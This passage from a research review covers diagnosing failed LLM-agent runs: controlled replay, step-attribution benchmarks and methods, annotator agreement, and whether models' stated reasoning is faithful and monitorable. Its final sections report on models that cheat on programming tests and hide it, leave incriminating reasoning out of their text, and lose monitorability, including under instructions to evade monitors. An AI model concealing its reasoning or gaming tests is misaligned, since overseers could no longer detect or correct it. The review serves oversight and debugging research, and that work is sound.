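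$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

The control was necessary because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps and changed nothing. This happened even though they had kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered when restarted just before its first irreversible action. Of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

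In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer a missing or incomplete email about compensation. The models proposed several changes:

| Replacement action | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a corrected email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
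| Step 34: look up another order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The agent often recovered when re-run from the same point without the last change, and the change stopped it from recovering. Without a control, the change would have looked merely useless. Five runs per arm are too few to settle a single case, since a result of three against zero could easily be chance. The benchmark's scores are based on averages over 62 failures.

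A successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause. In the table, changes at steps 34 and 43 both raised the success rate. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, and so would correcting the refund. Ma and colleagues likewise found failures that any of several edits could repair.

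A replay with a proper control can show that a particular change at a particular step makes this agent succeed more often from that point. This is often all an engineer needs, but someone assigning responsibility must still decide which changes correct a mistake and which only compensate for one.

### Finding the point of commitment

So far the investigator has had to suspect a step before testing it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a way to search the whole run. It treats the run as a causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and an experimenter can set one variable and observe what follows. The variables are the model's actions, the tools' results and the final outcome. The experimenter can replace an action or a tool result, edit the history or swap the model. They can also resample a step by keeping everything before it and repeatedly letting the same model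 choose again and continue the run from there.

Resampling changes nothing about the agent, so it measures how much the outcome depended on chance from the resampled step onwards. The problem is that resampling a step also redraws every step after it. Suppose that in the refund case only the wording of the search query varies, and the model's other choices are always the same for a given page. In 60% of runs the query brings up the outdated page, and in the rest it brings up the current one.

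| Resampled from | Runs that still pay | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, look up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Step 2, search for the policy | 60% | 40 points |
| Step 3, issue the refund | 100% | None |
| Step 4, write to the customer | 100% | None |

The order lookup at step 1 appears as important as the search at step 2, although the lookup is the same in every run. This is because restarting from step 1 also gives the agent another chance at step 2. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect, which here is step 2. This step is the point of commitment, after which resampling no longer prevents the failure.

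The rule is sensible, but its result depends on how many runs the investigator can do. If the model responds to the old page's date in 5% of cases, 20 runs will probably not show a clear effect at step 3, but a thousand would. The point of commitment would then move from step 2 to step 3, even though the agent hadn't changed.

Resampling also finds only the mistakes that an agent makes some of the time. If the search returns the outdated page for every query, the agent pays in every run, whichever step the investigator resamples, so no step would show any effect. To find this fault, the investigator has to replace the search result, as in the control-arm example.

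Searching every step also takes a lot of computation. Resampling each step of a 50-step run 20 times, and continuing to the end each time, takes about 25,500 new steps. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small program to predict from the log which steps are worth replaying. On kinds of task it hadn't seen in training, the program could pick five steps per run, and it found about 93% of the steps that a full set of replays ranked as most influential. An investigator could use such predictions to decide which steps to replay, but they don't replace the replays as evidence.

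### When two errors cause a failure together

Testing one step at a time gives misleading results when a failure requires two errors. Suppose the agent issues the wrong refund only if the search returns the outdated page and the model then overlooks the date on it. Each step, when re-run, has a 0.3 probability of going wrong again, independently of the other.

Let $v$ be the probability of the wrong refund when the investigator holds certain steps as they were and redraws the others:

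$$v(\text{neither}) = 0.09, \quad v(\text{search}) = v(\text{date}) = 0.3, \quad v(\text{both}) = 1$$

Redrawing only the search lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing only the date check has the same effect. These effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. The opposite error occurs if the investigator redraws both steps and then restores only the search. The probability then rises by just 0.21, so the search looks almost harmless.

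Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. The method adds the steps in every possible order, notes how much each step changes the probability when it joins, and averages the results:

$$\phi_{\text{search}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

The date check also gets 0.455, so the two shares add up to 0.91. With many steps there are too many orders to try them all, so Shah's program tries a random sample.

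Shah tested the method on a made-up causal model with the same structure and a third, irrelevant step. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, close to the correct values. In another made-up model with one decisive step, the rule for the point of commitment identified that step. Because the answers were known in advance, these tests show that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the right step in a real agent's failure. Equal Shapley values also don't mean that both errors deserve equal attention, since deleting an old page is easier than teaching a model to check dates.

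### Whether the replay restored the original state

All these experiments assume that the agent restarts from its original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that this assumption can be wrong without any visible sign. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, and continued from each one with a fixed script instead of a model. Five copies of each snapshot behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

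The snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator. The original run had already used some of its numbers, while every copy started again from the beginning. Saving and restoring the position removed all the differences. A developer would have missed the fault by comparing the copies only with each other, or by checking only the final grade, which never changed. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined came with a figure for how often an unchanged replay matched the original run. They propose requiring this figure for any claim about what caused an agent's failure.

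Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, audited replays in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps in which agents carry out tasks by writing code. They re-ran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an old set, with no model involved. They tested both the benchmark's declared settings and those settings with an extra rule that reset the random-number generator before each interaction. Each replay had to match in two separate attempts.

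| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the 26-case gap in the top row was superficial. In 25 of the rejected runs, the first difference was in the text giving a login token's expiry time. Ignoring such text is safe when the code stays the same, but a live agent would read it and might act on it. Four other runs produced the same output and verdict but left different records in the phone app's database.

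Even a replay that passed every check could leave the app in a different internal state. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed under both sets of rules and sent the same password-reset request in each version. The app gave the same response both times but wrote different data, because the random-number generator was in a different position. When they aligned the generators, the difference disappeared. In another test, logging out cancelled a login token in only one version. A later request needed that token, so it failed in that version's replay but changed a playlist in the other.

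The audit covers one old version of AppWorld and doesn't show how often such hidden differences would lead to a wrong diagnosis. They matter most when the investigator continues the run, because a later step may depend on something that no earlier output revealed. This is another reason to start both arms of an experiment from the same restored state. The comparison can then be valid even if that state differs slightly from the original, although the result may not apply to the original failure.

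### Irreversible actions and retired models

Returning a recorded result keeps a replay from sending an email or paying a customer a second time, but it doesn't recreate the action's effect on the outside system. Suppose the investigator replays the refund and then lets the agent run live from step 4. The agent has received the recorded confirmation of the payment, but if it checks the payment system, it finds no refund. Luan and colleagues therefore exclude such cases from SymTrace's guarantee unless the investigator resets or restores the outside system.

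The live part of a replay carries the opposite risk, because it can change real systems. With 20 runs in each arm, an agent connected to the real payment system could issue 40 refunds. The shop can use a copy of its own systems, but it can't copy a bank's systems or restore a supplier's database to an earlier state. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and Canale and Soulis worked entirely in a simulation, so their results come from conditions that many companies can't recreate.

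The model may also have changed. Luan and colleagues recorded the product name they requested from a hosted service but could not confirm which snapshot of the model produced the responses. Setting a seed may also fail to make a hosted model's output repeatable. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to one hosted model with the same seed, none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. On a serving system they controlled, all 34 answers matched.

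If the provider has retired the model, the investigator can replay the recorded steps but has to continue with a different model. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt their environment and let either the same model or another one continue. Swapping the model changed 61–94% of the later actions, depending on the direction and timing of the swap, compared with 16–67% when the same model continued. After an early swap, about three-quarters of the runs differed from the original at the next action.

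Gonuguntla used two small models that solved almost none of the tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. But the difference from the control runs is large enough that a replacement model can't substitute for the original. Without the shop's old model, an investigator could still test a new refund tool against the recorded request, but couldn't measure how the old model would have responded to the current policy page.

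## Whether reviewers can find the step that went wrong

A replay can test a suspected step, but someone first has to decide which step to test. A reviewer can read all four steps of the refund in a minute. But a web-browsing agent can take more than a hundred steps, and a company may have thousands of failed runs, so researchers have tried using language models to read them. How well this works depends on how well the models read and on whether a failed run has a single faulty step to find.

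### What counts as the decisive error step

The usual formal definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that results from replacing a mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one. The decisive error step is then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

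and the responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$.

This formula corrects an agent's action and keeps everything else the same. In the refund case, step 2 qualifies only if a better search query would have found the current policy. Otherwise the formula identifies step 3 or no step, even if the real fault is in the knowledge base.

The definition also depends on what happens after a step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues assume that all later actions are right as well. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong customer at step 2, fixes this at step 4, relies on an outdated policy at step 5 and enters a wrong amount at step 7. Either of the last two mistakes is enough to make the run fail. Read literally, the definition identifies step 2 as the step that went wrong, even though the agent repaired that mistake, because a run with no mistakes from step 2 onwards succeeds.

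*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the later steps adapt to the correction but doesn't assume that they are right. Correcting step 5 alone then still leaves the wrong amount, so no single step is decisive. *FALAT* instead looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would fix the amount, which here is steps 5 and 7. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover, which is step 5.

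These differences affect real labels. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which Zhang and colleagues' label marks an early failure. The coordinating agent recovered from that failure by giving the work to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error about a file that the coordinator had made up.

Failures with more than one cause are also common. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude read 95 failed runs in full, following a written protocol. It found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of them.

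Even a single error can be hard to locate once later steps have used it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a run in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports that they have five films in common. The right answer is six. The table was correct, but the agent at step 16 introduced the error by leaving out *Demon Slayer*.

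### Asking a model to find the step

Zhang and colleagues published their definition with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions. A program assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with a coordinator and specialized agents for browsing, files and code. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step.

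The benchmark's first tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and questioned it in three ways. These are the average scores, with short and long runs counting equally:

| Method | What the model does | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | Reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
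| Binary search | Says which half contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method found the right step only slightly more often than chance. Reading the full log helped the model identify which agent was at fault, but it found the exact step more accurately when it had less text to read. On the longest runs (more than 92 steps), all three methods scored close to zero.

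The answers were more useful when combined across runs. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures. That might be enough for a developer deciding which component to improve first, even if some answers about individual runs are wrong.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five recent commercial models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best score for identifying the exact step on short runs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs, at 39.3%. The models named the responsible agent more often, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest on both short runs (66.7%) and long runs (82.1%).

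The percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If those counts are right, the best result on long runs was 11 out of 28, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 58%, and the test is too small to show which of the top models is best. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to chance, though some of it could come from models having seen the public labels in training.

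### Checking constraints and following dependencies

Several newer methods give the model more structure to work with. AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, generates constraints from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the trace itself. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and an assertion that must then hold. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, AgentRx counts the options in the tool's response. Ordinary code checks the constraints where it can, and a language model checks the rest. A model judge then reads the trace along with a log of the violations, and picks the first violation that explains the failure.

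Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs themselves and compared AgentRx with a judge that used the same model, GPT-5, but had no constraints or checklist.

| Runs | Median length | Right step, judge alone | Right step, best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
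| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gain is clear for retail, where the agent has a written policy to follow, but small for Magentic-One, which has no such policy. For the cloud incidents, the judge scored best with a checklist of failure types and no constraints. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports a larger improvement of 23.6 percentage points over existing prompting methods, for an earlier version with 115 runs. The simplest version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents per trace, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

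A violation can also point to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator planned the rest of the task as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run much later. In the refund example, a constraint based on the current policy would likewise be violated at step 3, because 45 days is more than 30, and the judge would still have to trace the error back to the search.

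FALAT and DeFA try to work back in this way. FALAT first writes down how the task should go, without reading the agent's steps, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning can't influence it. It then marks suspicious steps and labels whether one builds on another, repeats it, corrects it or produces something that is never used. It drops errors that a later step corrected or that never reached the answer. A model then judges whether fixing each of the top three candidates would have made the run succeed, and compares the strongest candidate with the steps around it. FALAT doesn't re-run the agent to test these judgements.

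Rafi and colleagues report 46.0% accuracy on Who&When's short runs and 29.1% on its long ones. An earlier method that builds a causal graph reached 37.3% and 10.3% with the same models.

DeFA draws two graphs. One connects steps that exchange information, such as a request and its result, or a figure and a later calculation that uses it. The other starts from suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and which later steps used it. In a long trace, the model reads one segment in full with summaries of the others. With the open model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the step that went wrong in 52.7% of the 184 runs. AgentRx reached 38.6% with the same model, and the best of the seven competing methods reached 43.5%.

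The links between errors seem to matter. When Deng and colleagues removed these links from the last stage but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Long runs remain a problem, since DeFA was right in only 17.2% of those with 33 or more steps.

### Learning without step labels

Labelling steps is slow, so some researchers train detectors without labels. This is difficult because the most conspicuous step is often not the cause of the failure. A plausible but wrong tool argument can trigger error messages and retries that look far worse than the argument.

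Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use only runs that they know to have failed. A small open model reads the steps, and their system, SOAP, records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Most steps even in a failed run are normal, so the main patterns in these numbers describe normal behaviour. A step that fits a chosen group of patterns poorly gets a high error score $S(s_i)$. SOAP then passes some of the blame backwards:

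$$\tilde S(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step $i$ when it processes them, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. An early step with an unremarkable score can therefore rank first if many bad steps depend on it.

Using a model with nine billion parameters, SOAP found the step that went wrong in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. With Zhang and colleagues' three prompting methods, the same model found it in at most 17.5% of short runs and 16.1% of long ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels for a fifth of the runs to choose SOAP's settings, so the method isn't entirely label-free.

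*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector, OAT, on successful runs, which any working agent produces in quantity. OAT learns how activations normally change over a run and flags steps that depart from this pattern. It needed only 100 successful runs and is 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that question a language model. It flags a set of steps because Yeh and colleagues count every uncorrected error that contributed to a failure. In SOAP's tests, which required it to name a single step, its accuracy was only 16.7% on short runs and 10.1% on long ones. An unusual step may also be correct, since the agent may have found a new way to do the task.

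### Comparing the scores

| Method | Model | Who&When runs tested | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | All 184 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| FALAT, Rafi and colleagues | MiniMax 2.5 (short), DeepSeek V3.2 (long) | All 184 | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | A held-out half | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Direct question, Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra (short), Claude Opus 4.8 (long) | Apparently 91 | 52.4% | 39.3% |
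| DeFA, Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 52.7% for both together | |

These figures don't give a ranking. DeFA's combined score mostly reflects short runs, which make up two-thirds of the benchmark. If GPT-5.6 Terra's scores held for the whole benchmark, it would score about 47% without any special method. So better models may bring much of the improvement that the newer methods do. Nobody has yet tested FALAT or DeFA with the models that did best without a special method.

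The exact-step measure also exaggerates some differences. When GLM-5.2 read the whole trace at once, it named the labelled step in 17.9% of runs, but came within one step of it in 46.7%. For DeFA, the figures were 52.7% and 57.1%. Within three steps, the two were nearly equal, at 68.5% and 71.7%. When reading the whole trace, GLM-5.2 may often have miscounted the steps or picked an adjacent one. A reviewer who reads the neighbouring steps anyway would gain less from DeFA than the exact-step scores suggest.

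Testing on artificial errors raises scores much more than any of these methods does. Who&When Pro, the 2026 successor to Who&When, has 6,257 text traces in which researchers planted a known error, so the right answer isn't in dispute. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program on labelled traces to rank steps by the words and letter sequences they contain. The program found 90.9% of the planted errors, compared with 27.1% of natural ones in the TraceElephant benchmark and 37.5% in a set of 126 short Who&When runs. Length doesn't explain this gap, since those short runs average about nine steps and the traces with planted errors about six.

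The program still found 86.8% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the content words, so planted errors may have a recognizable form that natural ones lack. A method's score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well it would diagnose a company's own failures.

The completeness of the log also matters. According to Zheng and colleagues, TraceElephant found that access to full execution traces can substantially improve failure attribution.

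### When a model's activations do better than its answers

Even when a model names the wrong step, its activations might distinguish the right one. To test this, Zheng and colleagues gave failed runs to seven small open models, with half a billion to seven billion parameters, and saved the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the step labelled as wrong from the others. For each new run, the probe's prediction was the step it scored highest.

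The probes beat the models' answers in every case. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best way of asking found the faulty step in 14.3% of short runs and 7.1% of long ones, while the probe found it in 47.6% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name may be too strong. Unlike the questioned model, the probe learned from labelled examples, so it could have picked up patterns specific to the benchmark, such as the kind of step its annotators tend to blame. Duan and colleagues' program, which uses no language model, reached 37.5% on short runs from the same benchmark after similar training, so the training probably accounts for some of the probe's advantage.

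A second experiment gives better evidence that the models fail to use information they have. Among the parts of a model called attention heads, some tend to focus on the faulty step and others strongly affect the answer. Zheng and colleagues took a vote among the first group and fed the result into the second, which raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short runs from 14.3% to 30.2%. But they needed labelled runs to choose the heads that locate the error, and they didn't test large models, whose answers are already much better.

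### How people review failures

Human reviewers usually want to know what kinds of failure occur and where each one happened. They read a sample of failed runs, describe each failure in their own words, and group the descriptions into categories. The smaller the sample, the more likely they are to miss a rare fault. If one fault causes 5% of failures, the chance that it doesn't appear in 30 randomly chosen failures is $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$.

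Barke and colleagues followed such a procedure for AgentRx. Three annotators marked every failure in a trace, including those the agent recovered from, wrote a short note on each, and then chose the critical failure. They merged similar notes into categories until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure. They then stopped changing the definitions and used them to label 45 runs from other benchmarks. The work took 62.5 hours for 170 runs, or 22 minutes each.

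The result was nine categories:

- not following instructions or the plan
- inventing information
- calling a tool incorrectly
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding what the user wants
- lacking information from the user
- having no tool for the request
- running into a safety or access restriction
- losing the connection to a system

The frequency of each cause of failure varied greatly between agents. Missing information from the user caused a third of the retail failures and none of Magentic-One's, so one company's priorities may be wrong for another.

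The refund case shows a gap in this list. If the outdated page carried a date, a reviewer could say that the model misread the tool's output. If it didn't, the failure fits none of the nine categories, because the search tool worked properly but returned an old document. Barke and colleagues accept that their taxonomy may need extending.

The best-known taxonomy, MAST, covers teams of agents and has 14 categories in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the work. Its labels describe the general kind of failure but not where it began. Wang and colleagues assigned the MAST category "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in another 16, and a garbled handover, a misread result or a faulty task description in the rest. A developer who knows only that the checking failed can't tell whether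 the checker should have looked at the source of a fact or at the task description.

### How far annotators agree

All the accuracy figures assume that the human label is right. Luan and colleagues tested how consistent such labels are when they built SymFail, a set of 536 failed web tasks. After practising with shared guidelines, three annotators with software experience independently chose each run's failure categories and the earliest point at which somebody could have acted on the error. All three chose the same point in 73.88% of the runs, and at least two agreed in 95.90%.

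From these figures, two annotators picked at random would agree in about 81% of cases:

$$0.7388 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.9590 - 0.7388) \approx 0.81$$

This is a rough guide to the best score we could expect from a method against one person's labels. Current methods score well below that on natural failures, so disagreement between people doesn't explain most of the methods' errors. But a difference of two or three points between methods may reflect the annotators' preferences.

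People agreed less about categories than about places. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from guessing. It was 0.62 for SymFail's main category. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 for AgentRx, but from only 30 runs.

A fourth annotator then reviewed every SymFail run and could overrule the others. In 21.08% of runs, the final set of categories differed from the combined set chosen by the first three, so the published label often depends on the last reviewer's judgement. This figure isn't an error rate, because removing a category that one person had added counts as a change.

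Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct. A decisive error step is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but annotators only read the record of the original run. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators can't obtain a perfect replacement action or regenerate the run from it. A controlled replay could test some labels, but the main benchmarks rely on annotators' reading of the record.

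The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. When Claude reread 88 of the runs for Wang and colleagues, it placed the origin of the failure at the labelled step in 40, earlier in 37 and later in 11. In most of the 11 later cases, the label marked a real error that the agents had gone on to repair. Claude was looking for the point where the error entered, which isn't quite the same as the decisive step, and the researchers checked only the 11 later cases by hand. Still, a method that found the origin every time would lose many points on this benchmark.

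More seriously, a text search, which required no judgement, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 long runs. In 25 of these, the program around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the agent labelled as responsible for the failure was not the coordinator. Some of these runs may have failed anyway because of an earlier mistake, but nobody can tell how they would have ended without the filter.

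Using models to label the faulty step avoids the cost of human annotation, but the labels are hard to trust when the benchmark also tests models. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models voted on the faulty step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 766 runs, two agreed in 346, and people decided the remaining 384. If all three models made the same mistake, the unanimous label would be wrong, and a similar model tested later would be marked correct for repeating it.

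Diagnoses can be useful even if some labels are wrong. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to rewrite the written guidance for agents that edit spreadsheets. The agents' success rate on new tasks was then 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with guidance based on the usual analysis of failures. An investigator can also ask for several candidate steps instead of one. On the 126 short Who&When runs, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the labelled step first in 37.5% and among its top three in 77.8%, and three candidates are few enough to test by replay.

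## Whether an explanation given afterwards matches how the decision was made

Even after a replay confirms which step to correct, the investigator may not know why the model acted as it did. The shop's agent paid the refund at step 3 after reading the outdated page. It may have applied its 60-day limit, it may have given in to an insistent customer, or it may approve almost any refund when the order looks genuine. Deleting the old page would help only if the model applied the limit.

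The investigator may have three kinds of explanation: reasoning the model wrote before it acted, the answer it gave when someone later asked why it issued the refund, and an account computed by a program from the model's inputs or the numbers inside it.

| Explanation | Example for the refund | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | "The order is 45 days old and the policy allows 60, so I can refund it." | The model pays just as often when the page gives a limit of 30 days |
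| Answer to a later question | "I checked that the policy was current and then applied it." | The log shows no such check |
| Computed account | A program scores the number 60 on the page as the strongest influence | Changing the number to 30 doesn't affect the payment |

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. It can be factually correct without being faithful. For example, a model might say it paid a refund because the order was within the 60 days stated on the policy page. Even if that is true of the order, the explanation is unfaithful if the model would have paid regardless of the time limit. An explanation can also be faithful but omit an important influence, such as the customer's threat to complain.

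### The case for relying on stated reasoning

The main argument for trusting a language model's stated reasoning is based on how these models are built. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Without writing, the model can therefore do only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that a hard enough task forces a model to do some of its reasoning in text, and that people can normally understand this text because models learned to write from human language.

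Models also tend to reason in text when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report that misbehaving models have often written out their intentions, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Training could remove this habit, so it is less dependable than a need to reason in text.

The argument from necessity is weakest for decisions like the refund. Any current model can compare 45 with 60 without writing anything down, so it may not need the text it writes about the comparison. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and leave out the rest.

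Experiments show that a model's written reasoning can control its action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that had to work out from a history whether a file was locked before deciding whether to move it. The history had two versions, one ending with the file locked and the other with it unlocked. With its own reasoning, one small model moved the file in 4 cases when it was locked and in 37 when it was unlocked. When the experimenters combined the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one, the model moved the locked file in 39 cases. A second model showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. The equivalent test for the refund would be to change "60 days" to "30 days" in the model's reasoning, leave the page unchanged, and check whether the agent still paid.

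The effect of the reasoning text on a decision depends on when the model writes it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and inserted a sentence saying that a different move was correct. The more strongly the agent already favoured a move, the less the sentence changed its choice (a rank correlation of −0.42). The sentence also had less effect when it was inserted later in the reasoning. So the last paragraphs before an action may do little to determine it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' activations that similarly found that models sometimes settle on an answer early and keep writing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of the text to how hard the task is.

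An agent's action can follow from its stated decision even when that decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents in a social simulation carried out their stated decisions but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between words and actions varied about tenfold depending on how a program extracted the decision from the text. An agent that states its decision in a fixed format is much easier to check.

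### Measuring whether a reader can use the reasoning

Monitorability is how well a model's written reasoning lets a reader, human or machine, predict what matters about the model's behaviour. People who oversee agents mainly need this, and may not need a complete account of the model's computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two parts of it: whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and whether it includes everything a person would need to reach the same output. On hard tasks, several leading models of the time scored high on both.

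*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes a broader set of tests developed by OpenAI. A second model reads the reasoning, but not the final answer, and tries to predict something about the first model's behaviour. Some tests measure whether the second model can detect an outside influence, such as a hint in the prompt. Others measure whether the reasoning reveals the steps a task needs or predicts a property of the final response.

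In a recent setback for people who rely on stated reasoning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had lower monitorability in these tests than the previous model. Astra could control its reasoning text better and was less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintended.

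The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, an instruction that a support agent does not have. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. But if a model writes less for any reason, an investigator has less to read.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such declines. Training rewards reasoning that helps produce a good answer, and monitoring works only as long as that reasoning also happens to contain what the monitor needs. When Anwar and colleagues trained an open model to reason more briefly, its monitorability on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale.

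They then trained the model so that its reasoning $Z$ would carry more information about its output $O$ than the prompt $X$ already did. The quantity they increased is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(O; Z \mid X)$$

which is zero if the reasoning tells a reader nothing new about the output. This recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the saving in length. In another experiment, they started from a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. A monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, with few false alarms. That is a large improvement, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

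### Why the text alone can't reveal an omission

Suppose the stated reasoning for the refund never mentions the customer's insistence. Either the insistence had no effect, or it had an effect that the model left out. The text is the same in both cases, so an investigator can't tell which is true by reading it. They have to remove the insistent messages, run the model again and see whether the refund disappears. Mentioning a factor also proves little, because a model can cite a policy that made no difference to its decision.

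Experiments on faithfulness plant a hint in the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and if so, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt suggested an answer, and in another, the correct option in all the worked examples was A. The models of the time followed these cues, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the cues and instead contained plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

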